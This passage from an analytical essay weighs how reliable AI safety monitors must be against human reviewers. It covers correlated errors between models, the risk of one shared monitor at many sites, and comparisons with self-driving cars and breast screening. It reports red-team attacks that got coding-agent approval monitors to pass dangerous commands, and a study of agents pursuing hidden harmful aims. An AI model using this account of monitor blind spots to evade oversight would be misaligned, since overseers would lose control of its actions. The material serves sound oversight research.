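Aswad, Carozza and colleagues chair the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, they welcomed the chance of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages that Meta had served poorly. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that mistakes with these can be disastrous where human rights are at stake. They did not ask for perfection, but they want independent oversight whether people or machines make the decisions, and they asked Meta to publish test results showing how its models perform in different cultures and conflict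 zones.

That request addresses the main gap in Meta's evidence. A model could make 13% fewer errors overall but twice as many in the language of a country at war, where a wrongly removed post might have been a warning or evidence of a crime. With results for each language, Meta could keep human reviewers where they make fewer errors than the model. The results would also have to include the reviewers' error rates, because people may also make many errors in a language that few moderators speak.

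### Whether visible errors lead to rejection

In most documented cases, organisations whose AI monitors made errors kept the monitor and changed something around it. Many participants in the algorithm aversion experiments, by contrast, abandoned an algorithm after seeing it err, even when people did worse. The documented cases are a limited sample, since organisations that decide against a monitor rarely announce it.

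Anthropic and OpenAI both took this approach with their coding monitors. When Apollo Research found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic gave the monitor more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised monitor caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic also made some rules absolute, including one that auto mode should never approve sending secrets outside the company. OpenAI's testers found ways to trick Auto-review into approving commands, and OpenAI kept it in service while working on fixes.

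Meta applies a much stricter rule to RADAR's sources of code than to RADAR itself. Many of the changes RADAR reviews come from an AI agent that follows runbooks, which are standing instructions for one kind of job. A runbook qualifies for automatic approval only if it has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, and Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused one. This is close to a perfection standard, but it causes little disruption because changes from a barred runbook go to a human reviewer instead.

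Meta's rule doesn't account for how many changes a runbook makes. Suppose two runbooks each cause one incident per 10,000 changes. The one that makes 10 changes a day has about a 6% chance of causing an incident within 60 days, while the one that makes 100 a day has about a 45% chance. Meta would be more likely to bar the busier runbook, although the two are equally safe per change. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety for a runbook that makes few changes. After 300 changes without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 1%.

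Universities provide the clearest examples of organisations rejecting AI monitors. In August 2023, Vanderbilt University switched off the AI-writing detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company. Turnitin said its detector wrongly flagged about 1% of papers, so Vanderbilt calculated that the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university had submitted the year before. The university also objected that it couldn't see how the detector reached its decisions.

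People are poor at spotting AI-written text. When researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-written answers to real exams, the markers, who didn't know about the experiment, failed to notice 94% of them. Catherine Gao of Northwestern University and colleagues told reviewers that some of the scientific abstracts they were reading were machine-written. The reviewers identified 68% of these but also wrongly suspected 14% of the genuine abstracts. If Turnitin's 1% false-alarm rate was right, its detector raised far fewer false alarms than Gao's reviewers.

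Vanderbilt's decision was nevertheless sound. Teachers don't normally guess whether each paper was written by AI, so the detector wasn't replacing a reviewer who would falsely suspect 14% of students. Without it, a teacher would mostly raise a case after finding something specific, such as an invented reference, which the student can answer, whereas an innocent student has nothing specific to rebut in a detector's score. The errors may also fall more heavily on non-native English speakers. Stanford researchers found that seven other detectors wrongly flagged, on average, about 61% of their English essays.

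Whether the detector is worth using depends heavily on the penalty. Suppose students wrote 10% of the 75,000 papers with AI and the detector caught 85% of those. It would find 6,375 AI-written papers and wrongly flag 675 honest ones. Punishing students because of a flag would make sense only if a false accusation did less than about nine times as much harm as an undetected AI-written paper. Suspending an honest student surely does more harm than that. If a flag led only to a conversation about how the student wrote the paper, the detector could easily do more good than harm, and many universities kept it.

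Vanderbilt multiplied an error rate by the number of papers, considered what an error would do to a student and decided that the total was too high. It was not reacting to a single mistake. Switching the detector off left the university with markers who miss most AI-written work, but that is a reason to change how it sets exams, not to turn the detector back on.

A Maryland school district responded more mildly to a far more visible failure. In October 2025 an AI system monitoring the cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County mistook a student's crisp packet for a gun. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed him. The district's security staff had already checked the image and cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't know that and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. In the following days, the superintendent defended the system, saying it had done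 its job by raising an alert for people to check.

That defence is right about the detector but too lenient towards the district. Guns are so rare in schools that almost every alert will be false. If a district has 5,000 cameras and each produces one false alarm a year, staff will receive about 14 a day. They can dismiss most of these in seconds, so a false alarm does little harm unless it reaches armed police, who could kill a student. The person the district had in place to catch such errors did catch this one, but the police still came.

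Removing the detector would have prevented this incident, but it would also have left most of the cameras unwatched, since schools don't have the staff to watch thousands of live feeds. The size of that loss depends on how often the detector finds real guns in time. In January 2025 a system from the same company, Omnilert, failed to detect the gun in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school, and the district blamed the gunman's position relative to the cameras. Keeping the detector in Baltimore County was defensible provided no alert could reach the police until someone had confirmed it.

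## Errors that AI models share and the case for a stricter standard

A second monitor can catch most of what the first one misses or add nothing, depending on whether the two miss the same commands. Errors are correlated when two reviewers, or many copies of one reviewer, make them on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Thousands of companies can run copies of one monitor, whereas the people it replaces differ in what they know and when they get tired. This difference is the main reason to require a monitor to perform better than people rather than equally well.

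### How alike the errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, the answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. On a larger leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Matches were more common between models from the same company or with the same underlying design. They were also more common when both models were more accurate, even if the models came from different companies.

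This measure doesn't carry over directly to a monitor that can only allow or block. Each command has only one wrong answer, so two monitors that are both wrong about a command always give the same answer. An operator needs to know how often both are wrong at once.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that comes closer. It compares two models' rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. If they match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, they score 0.5. Unrelated errors score 0 and identical ones score 1. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. For two yes-or-no reviewers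 with equal error rates, the simple version equals the ordinary correlation between their errors.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The team could not establish why, but harder questions explained little of the trend. It was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

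The closest evidence on pairs of monitors comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They asked 15 open models of very different sizes to judge whether claims were true, then counted the false claims that both models in a pair accepted. Accepting a false claim resembles a monitor allowing a dangerous command. The correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.25.

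Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's internal activity instead of its answer. The probes' errors had a correlation of 0.28, although they could have fallen on different claims if the models reached the same answers by different routes. Pairs of probes accepted 9% of false claims together, compared with 13% for pairs of answers, but almost all of that reduction came from the probes' greater accuracy.

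Newer and stronger models share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right on 91–93% of 400 general pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60. For five small open models, the correlations on the same two sets were 0.20 and 0.29. The three strong models come from different companies, so buying from separate suppliers would not have made their errors independent.

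Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this. If the key were wrong on 3% of pairs and each judge erred independently 5% of the time, the judges would score about 92%, and their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.33 even though they share no real weakness. As judges become more accurate, the key accounts for a larger share of their apparent errors. But mistakes in the key can't explain everything, because Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of 0.28 for answers and 0.36 for probes on simple curated statements with almost no labelling errors.

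### From test questions to dangerous commands

Models can also make the same errors because some cases are hard for everyone, and a test that mixes very easy and very hard questions will produce correlated errors among people too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) checks for this with a test in which 100 people had labelled every item. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were unrelated. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, but it fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items that people had found about equally hard. Difficulty for people therefore accounts for little of the correlation.

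The general questions in these tests contain everything a model needs to answer them, but commands often lack information a monitor needs to judge them. When a command breaks a rule that the user never stated, any monitor that reads only the request and the command will tend to miss it, whoever built the monitor. Two coding monitors could therefore share far more misses on vague requests than a correlation of 0.25 suggests, and far fewer once the user states the limits. The tests are good evidence that models share blind spots, but an operator can't apply a correlation from them to its own commands.

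*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 open models as monitors on code with planted sabotage. It found that better monitors agreed with one another more, largely because they spotted the same sabotage. Pairing models from different families brought no measurable gain.

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google read 50 records of agents at work. In half of them, the agent was pursuing a hidden harmful aim. Each model rated how suspicious the agent looked, from 0 to 10, and the three then exchanged short messages until they agreed on a rating. The agreed ratings were more accurate than the averages of the separate ratings on 19 of the 25 harmful records. No harmless record received a high average score before or after discussion.

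Discussion did not clearly beat the best of the three models working alone, although nobody could have known beforehand which model that would be. It also removed whatever independence the models had. When Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues asked each model for a fresh rating afterwards, 417 of 447 ratings repeated the agreed number exactly. An operator should therefore count three monitors as one reviewer once they have discussed a case. On two other tasks, estimating the number of disks in a jar and judging research papers, groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. The team did not test copies on the monitoring task.

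### When a second reviewer helps

Suppose a command runs only if two reviewers both allow it, and each of them misses a share p of dangerous commands. Write J for the share that both miss. If their misses were unrelated, J would be p × p. The covariance of their misses is the amount by which J exceeds this, J − p². Each reviewer's misses have a variance of p(1 − p), and the correlation ρ is the covariance divided by that variance:

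ρ = (J − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

J = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. Dividing J by p gives p + ρ(1 − p), the probability that the second reviewer misses a command that the first has missed. The table uses a miss rate of 10% for each reviewer.

| Correlation of misses | Second reviewer misses what the first missed | Both miss |
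|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 32.5% | 3.25% |
| 0.44 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.56 | 60% | 6% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.25, the pair misses more than three times as many dangerous commands as an operator would expect from multiplying the two miss rates. The second monitor still catches about two-thirds of the dangerous commands that the first one misses, which is a large gain for one more model call.

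The middle column also shows how good a person would have to be to replace the second monitor. A person who misses half of all dangerous commands, but whose errors are independent of the first monitor's, would bring the joint rate down to 5%. A second AI does equally well if its errors have a correlation of about 0.44 with the first monitor's. The AI is the better choice at the correlation of 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues measured, while the person is better at the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured.

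Few people who approve commands all day catch half of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's testers, whose errors were nearly independent of auto mode's, missed 86% of them. Adding a reviewer like that to an AI monitor that misses 10% would lower the miss rate only to 8.6%. A second AI would lower it further unless the correlation between its errors and the first AI's exceeded 0.85.

Shared errors have one benefit, which is fewer false alarms when two reviewers must both approve a command before it runs. Either reviewer can block a command, so if each has a false alarm rate of 2% and their false alarms are unrelated, the pair blocks nearly 4% of harmless commands. That falls to 2% if their false alarms coincide completely.

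Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that k correlated ones are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more with the same correlation could never raise that figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The panel did clearly worse than its best member on two of three sets of questions and matched it on the third. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product descriptions for online shops, found that 21 set-ups were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although that panel did beat every single judge. An operator who already has three or four models voting would probably gain little by expanding the panel to ten.

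### One monitor at 1,000 sites

Most operators run a single monitor rather than a panel, and they share that monitor with other operators. Suppose a software update starts placing junctions inside test folders at 1,000 sites in the same week, so that every agent that clears out such a folder risks deleting live files. Suppose also that each site's reviewer has a 10% chance of missing the danger.

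The expected number of misses is 100, whether or not the errors are correlated. If the 1,000 reviewers err independently, the actual number will almost always fall between about 80 and 120, and the chance that all 1,000 miss is negligible. If the sites run identical monitors that all respond the same way, there is a 90% chance that no monitor misses and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do.

These two situations are equal under the expected-cost formula, because ten misses count as ten times the harm of one. That is about right for many kinds of damage. A programmer who loses a day's work is no worse off because strangers lose theirs too. In such cases, shared errors give no reason for a stricter standard.

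The two situations differ when harm grows faster than the number of misses. If ten hospitals lose their patient records, neighbouring hospitals can take their patients and lend them staff, but if 1,000 lose their records at once, no unaffected neighbours are left to help. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of misses, so that ten misses are 100 times as bad as one.

| Errors across the 1,000 sites | Expected misses | Expected harm if proportional | Expected harm if squared |
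|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 100 | about 10,100 |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 100 | 100 | about 32,600 |
| Identical | 100 | 100 | 100,000 |

Identical errors cause about ten times the expected harm of independent ones. Giving the sites different models whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 would remove about two-thirds of that harm, but would still leave three times as much as independent reviewers would.

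Shared errors are safer when harm grows more slowly than the number of misses. Suppose all 1,000 sites hold a copy of the same secret, and the first leak does nearly all the damage. Independent reviewers would almost certainly miss at least one leak, while identical monitors would have a 90% chance of keeping the secret safe.

This applies only when the sites face the same danger. If 1,000 sites running the same monitor each face a different dangerous command, a monitor that misses 10% of such commands will miss roughly 100 of them, much as 1,000 different people with the same miss rate would. Most ordinary coding accidents differ from site to site because users have different projects and make different requests. Sites face the same danger at once mainly when they have something in common, such as a software update, a popular tool or an attacker.

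### People share errors too

Human reviewers are not fully independent either. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program from one specification. The individual versions were very reliable, but in a million test runs two or more of them failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than independence would predict. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

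Kohli estimated how much the human labellers' errors overlapped. Ten people were worth about 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The nine models had correlations of 0.33 to 0.39 on the same sets. The human figure is rough because Kohli drew labels at random from everyone's answers, and so could not detect whether certain people tended to think alike. It suggests that people share errors, though less often than models do.

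In the example of 1,000 sites, if harm grows with the square of the number of misses, a correlation of 0.1 between people's errors would raise the expected harm from about 10,100 to about 19,100. That is still only about a fifth of the expected harm from identical monitors with the same miss rate.

Fatigue matters more, even if each person errs independently. If everyone is tired enough to miss 86% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, about 864 of the 1,000 sites will suffer. The expected harm is then about 747,000, more than seven times that of identical monitors that miss 10%.

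### How quickly someone repairs the fault

A fault in a shared monitor needs only one repair, while retraining 1,000 people takes far longer, and some of them will forget. But the fault does damage everywhere the monitor is used until someone notices it, and a case involving a cartoon on Facebook shows how long that can take.

In September 2020 a user in Colombia posted a cartoon that reworked the crest of the national police to show three officers beating a person on the ground. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a human reviewer at Meta wrongly added the image to a bank of banned images that software compares with what people post. The software then removed copies of the cartoon across the platform, including the original user's post, by then 16 months old. Users appealed against 215 of these removals and won 210 times, but the image stayed in the bank.

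People had several chances to catch the mistake. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this kind of bank. When the original user appealed, Meta wrongly upheld the removal, this time under a different rule. The successful appeals alerted an engineering team, but a month later the image was still in the bank. Once the Board chose the case, Meta reversed all the remaining removals and the related penalties.

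The cartoon therefore supports both sides of the argument. One person's wrong decision became a mass removal because software repeated it. But all the removals came from a single entry, so once Meta decided to reverse them, it could do so by deleting that entry. That would not have worked if hundreds of reviewers had each misjudged the cartoon for their own reasons.

The delay mattered more than the number of copies. If a wrong entry removes 20 posts a day, it removes 600 in a month but only 40 in two days. In its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta said that some of its teams already pull heavily appealed images for a second look within 48 hours. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a few successful appeals. Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that they would mislead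 without context, so outsiders cannot tell how often such entries occur.

Repair works less well for misses, which users tend to notice later than false alarms. Some damage is beyond repair by the time anyone reacts, as with the 48,000 deleted files. A supplier can make repair more useful by releasing updates to a few sites first, so that the first miss serves as a warning to the rest.

### Whether operators can buy different errors

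An operator who worries about shared errors can look for a second reviewer that errs differently, but there is little evidence that choosing a model from another company achieves this. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all combined models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues found that, with one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. The two models' accuracy mattered more than whether they were related.

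Strong and small models tend to make different errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of six strong models and those of five small ones. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, compared with 11% for the strong ones. On those averages, two strong models would both be wrong on about 5.5% of cases, and a strong and a small model on about 4.8%. Using a small model as the second reviewer would therefore reduce shared errors by less than one percentage point, while raising many more false alarms.

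Giving reviewers different information looks much more promising. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) had twelve small models from four families check payments. Each model read one of three separate sources of evidence, such as the invoice or the company's own file on the supplier. When false information led monitors to approve a fraudulent payment, it misled models from every family, but only those that had read the affected source. A rule that required approval from monitors reading at least two different sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that only counted votes was equally safe but blocked 7.4%.

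Similarly, in the case of the deleted files, a second language model that saw only the user's request and the command would probably have missed the same problem as the first, but a short program that checks whether a folder contains junctions would have caught it. Such a program needs very little computing power. Zanolini also found that adding a rule-based program to the twelve models fixed a weakness that no method of counting the models' votes could fix.

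Payments suit this method because companies keep several records of the same transaction. Many commands, such as deleting old branches, have no second record of what the user meant, so an independent check requires asking the user.

### Attackers and repeatable gaps

Attackers, unlike accidents, target a monitor's weak spots. A monitor that misses 10% of a varied set of dangerous commands may miss one particular kind every time. An attacker who finds that kind can expect to succeed on nearly every attempt, and to repeat this at every site with the same monitor until the supplier fixes it. With 1,000 different reviewers, a trick that works on one may fail on the next, so an attacker gains more from finding a gap in a shared monitor.

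Willison had predicted a coding agent security disaster in 2026, and he doubted that any version of auto mode could catch harmful software installed as a routine step in project setup. That step looks to a monitor like the hundreds of legitimate ones it has to allow. If he is right, lowering a monitor's average miss rate won't stop it from missing this kind of attack.

People also have weaknesses that attackers can exploit repeatedly. Fraudsters send the same email to thousands of employees because a predictable share will fall for it, and tired reviewers would hardly slow an attacker down. The security argument is therefore a reason to judge monitors by a different test, not to go back to approval prompts. A miss rate on a fixed set of cases measures how well a monitor handles accidents like those in the set. For attacks, an operator needs to know how long it takes skilled testers, who are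 allowed to study the monitor and adapt to it, to find an attack that works repeatedly, and how long the supplier then takes to fix the weakness. Where a single successful attack would be intolerable, the operator should assume that such a weakness exists and keep the agent away from anything an attacker would want.

### Accountability and double standards

A person who approves a disastrous command can explain why and can lose their job over it, but nobody can discipline a monitor. If the problem is that nobody answers for the monitor's mistakes, the remedy is to make the operator or the supplier answer for them. Some critics instead conclude that a monitor should make fewer errors than a person before it takes over the decision. That doesn't follow, because a lower miss rate would leave the remaining victims with just as little recourse.

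People harmed by a decision may also want to contest it. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* recommends telling users why a platform removed their post and whether a person or a machine decided. It also recommends letting them add context the reviewer may have missed. Meta added such an option for appeals about hate speech, and in February 2024 it received more than seven million of these appeals. Eight in ten of the people who appealed used the option, and a third of those said their post was a joke.

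An appeal helps only if the second decision can differ from the first. The Board describes a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza that Meta's software removed. Meta then rejected the user's appeal based on a software score, without human review. An appeal decided this way is like a second reviewer whose errors have a correlation close to 1 with the first reviewer's. Appeals also don't correct misses, since people harmed by a miss often don't know that a monitor was involved. Contestability is therefore a good reason to require an independent appeal against false alarms, whether the monitor is a person or a machine, but it doesn't settle how many misses to accept.

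The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics often apply a double standard by asking algorithms for more transparency than people can offer, since people's accounts of their own decisions are often incomplete or invented afterwards. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations justify asking more of algorithms than of people.

The debate is about transparency, but the same question arises for errors, and much of the answer depends on scale. Organisations already check people more closely when their decisions affect more cases. A clerk who decides one claim faces fewer checks than an official who writes the rule for deciding a million. The reviewer who added the cartoon to Meta's bank was more like the official, and deserved closer checking than a colleague who removed a single post. The same principle applies when a monitor is held to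 a stricter standard because 1,000 sites will repeat its mistakes. But it is a double standard to ask more of a monitor at one site only because it is a machine, and this reduces safety if the person who keeps the job misses more than the monitor would.

### How much stricter

The example of 1,000 sites gives a general rule. Suppose again that harm grows with the square of the number of misses, that people miss a share h of dangers independently of one another, and that identical monitors miss a share p together. The expected harm is about (1,000 × h)² with people and p × 1,000² with monitors. It is no greater with monitors if p is at most about h².

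| People's miss rate | Highest acceptable miss rate for the monitor, harm proportional | Highest acceptable miss rate for the monitor, harm squared |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 86% | 86% | 75% |

The stricter standard is hard to meet only when human reviewers catch most dangerous commands. If reviewers perform like Anthropic's testers, the standard allows a miss rate of up to 75%, and auto mode's rate of 11% is far below that. If they are experts who miss 5%, a shared monitor could miss no more than one dangerous command in 400, or 0.25%, so auto mode's rate would be far too high.

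The limit also depends on how many sites meet the danger before someone repairs the fault. For n sites, the exact version of the rule is:

p ≤ h² + h(1 − h)/n

If people miss 10%, the monitor may miss at most 10% when one site is exposed, 5.5% with two sites, 1.9% with ten and about 1% with 1,000. The limit falls mostly within the first ten sites, so a supplier has to catch a fault very early to justify a looser one. The limit is also looser if people share errors. With a correlation of 0.1 between people, it rises from about 1% to about 1.9% for 1,000 sites.

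The square is an assumption, and an operator or regulator would have to replace it with an estimate of how harm actually grows. The human baseline is strict enough for ordinary coding mistakes, which affect different projects at different times and do each user roughly the same harm. A stricter limit is appropriate for a monitor that protects hospitals, banks or power companies from a danger that could hit them all in the same week.

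No single operator has much reason to adopt that limit. A hospital that runs the shared monitor faces a 10% chance of losing its records whether or not 999 others would lose theirs on the same day. Losing them at the same time as the others would be worse, because no neighbour could help, but switching to a different monitor would protect only that hospital and barely reduce the chance of a general failure. The stricter standard has to come from the supplier, which can see how many sites depend on its monitor, and from a regulator, which can see how many suppliers an industry depends on.

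## How other safety fields chose their standard

Regulators and health services have already had to decide how well a machine must perform before it takes over judgements from people. The rules for self-driving cars, breast screening and railways mostly use the performance of existing systems as a baseline, and none of them requires perfection. They differ on which people a machine must match and whether matching them is enough.

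### The careful and competent driver

Engineers say that a self-driving car has a positive risk balance if it is safer than a car with a human driver. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this a common standard but mentions stricter ones, such as comparing the car only with unimpaired drivers or aiming for no crashes in which it is at fault.

Britain chose one of the stricter comparisons. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or reckless. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall, which a lower crash rate per mile does not guarantee. If self-driving cars had 10% fewer crashes per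 mile but led people to travel 20% more miles, crashes would rise by 8%.

The British government published its draft principles in June 2026 in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). It proposes to require automated vehicles to perform as well as a careful and competent human driver, but no better. The government gives three reasons: nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, a draft United Nations regulation also uses the careful and competent driver standard, and asking for more would delay the safety benefits. The standard is not yet in force. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association, BIBA (2026), the consultation was due to run until 9 September, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027.

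The draft sets no numerical target either, because trials in Britain are too small to show whether a vehicle meets one. Assessors would look for the behaviour of a careful driver, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar test for automated lane-keeping, in which the system would have to drive as well as someone who qualifies to train as a driving examiner.

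A self-driving car that passes its tests before going into service may still fail in situations the tests left out. The British scheme partly covers this gap by requiring the government to review the safety of the whole self-driving fleet every year.

### Waymo and the average driver

The best data on self-driving cars use the average driver as the baseline. By June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

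| Crashes involving | Expected with average drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

To build the human benchmark, Waymo used police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. This correction makes Waymo look better by comparison, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

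Waymo would like to compare its cars with attentive, unimpaired drivers too, but nobody can calculate those drivers' crash rate without knowing how many miles people drive in that state. The missing rate matters less because Waymo's cars are so much safer than the average driver. A careful driver would have to avoid more than four in five of the average driver's injury crashes, including those that other people cause, to do better than Waymo. If Waymo's cars were only 10% better than average, Waymo could not tell from its data whether they met the British standard.

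Outside researchers found a smaller but still large advantage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

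The researchers had to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, since companies also log scrapes that most drivers would ignore. Only 22% of the 736 self-driving crashes they considered met that test. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their mileage.

Even 271 million miles is too few to compare death rates reliably. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had only about three over that distance. According to a study quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, proving a car's reliability on deaths and injuries could take between hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of miles. Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before each software release, using a separate set of tests and arguments called a safety case, and does not treat its crash record as proof.

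### The cost of waiting for near-perfection

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND argued that holding self-driving cars to a near-perfect standard would lead to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver. They improve to about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070.

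Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Introducing automated vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in most scenarios in the short term and in all of them in the long term, though sometimes by very little. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the user supplies assumptions about how fast the cars spread and improve, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. The results therefore depend on those assumptions and are not a forecast.

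The crucial assumption is that self-driving cars improve faster when more people use them. If cars 10% safer than human drivers drove 5% of all miles, they would prevent only about 0.5% of deaths, or fewer than 200 a year at the 2016 toll of 37,000. Most of the benefit comes later, from much better cars. If developers could build those cars without selling the mediocre ones first, waiting for them would cause far fewer additional deaths.

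Waymo's record suggests that driverless cars can outperform human drivers before they are widely used, at least in some cities. Its cars have driven 271 million miles, less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year, and already have less than a fifth of the average injury crash rate. They did this in places with little snow, so wider use may still be necessary to learn about other conditions. Waymo put driverless cars on public roads long before anyone could measure their death rate, so it did not wait for perfection.

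Kalra accepted that the best policy probably lies between the two scenarios, because one crash could cause a backlash that halts the industry. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving vehicle company and said this had not influenced the work.

The safety engineer Phil Koopman objects to judging self-driving cars by total harm alone. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that they cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. Most people would find that unacceptable despite the lives saved. Koopman wants self-driving cars to meet several minimum conditions at once. The cars should do no more harm overall than human drivers, should not shift risk onto an identifiable group, and should not break traffic rules without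 good reason.

Koopman is right that totals can hide a serious problem. Even someone who cares only about the number of deaths should look for clusters, because a cluster often has a single cause that engineers can fix. Waymo's injury figures show no shift of risk onto people outside cars, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. They do not cover some other behaviour that worries Koopman, such as blocking fire engines. Similarly, a monitor could miss fewer dangerous commands overall than people do but let through more leaks of customer data, and the customers would have good reason to object.

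Koopman thinks that once a car is no worse than human drivers on average and meets the other conditions, regulators should not hold it back to make it even safer on average. He and Kalra disagree mainly about what else to check.

### Breast screening and the non-inferiority margin

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each scan. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely reduce this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or reading with AI support.

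*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The AI scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 9 or below, and two read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists looked at after forming their own view. At least one radiologist therefore read every scan, and the trial compared one or two radiologists using AI with two working without it.

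MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. An ordinary trial tests whether a new method is better than the old one, while a non-inferiority trial tests whether it could be worse by more than a fixed amount, called the non-inferiority margin, which researchers choose in advance. A somewhat worse method may be acceptable if it has some other advantage, which here was less work for radiologists, who are scarce.

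The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan, either before the next one is due or within two years. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others grew too quickly for anyone to have seen them. AI support would pass if the researchers could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than under double reading.

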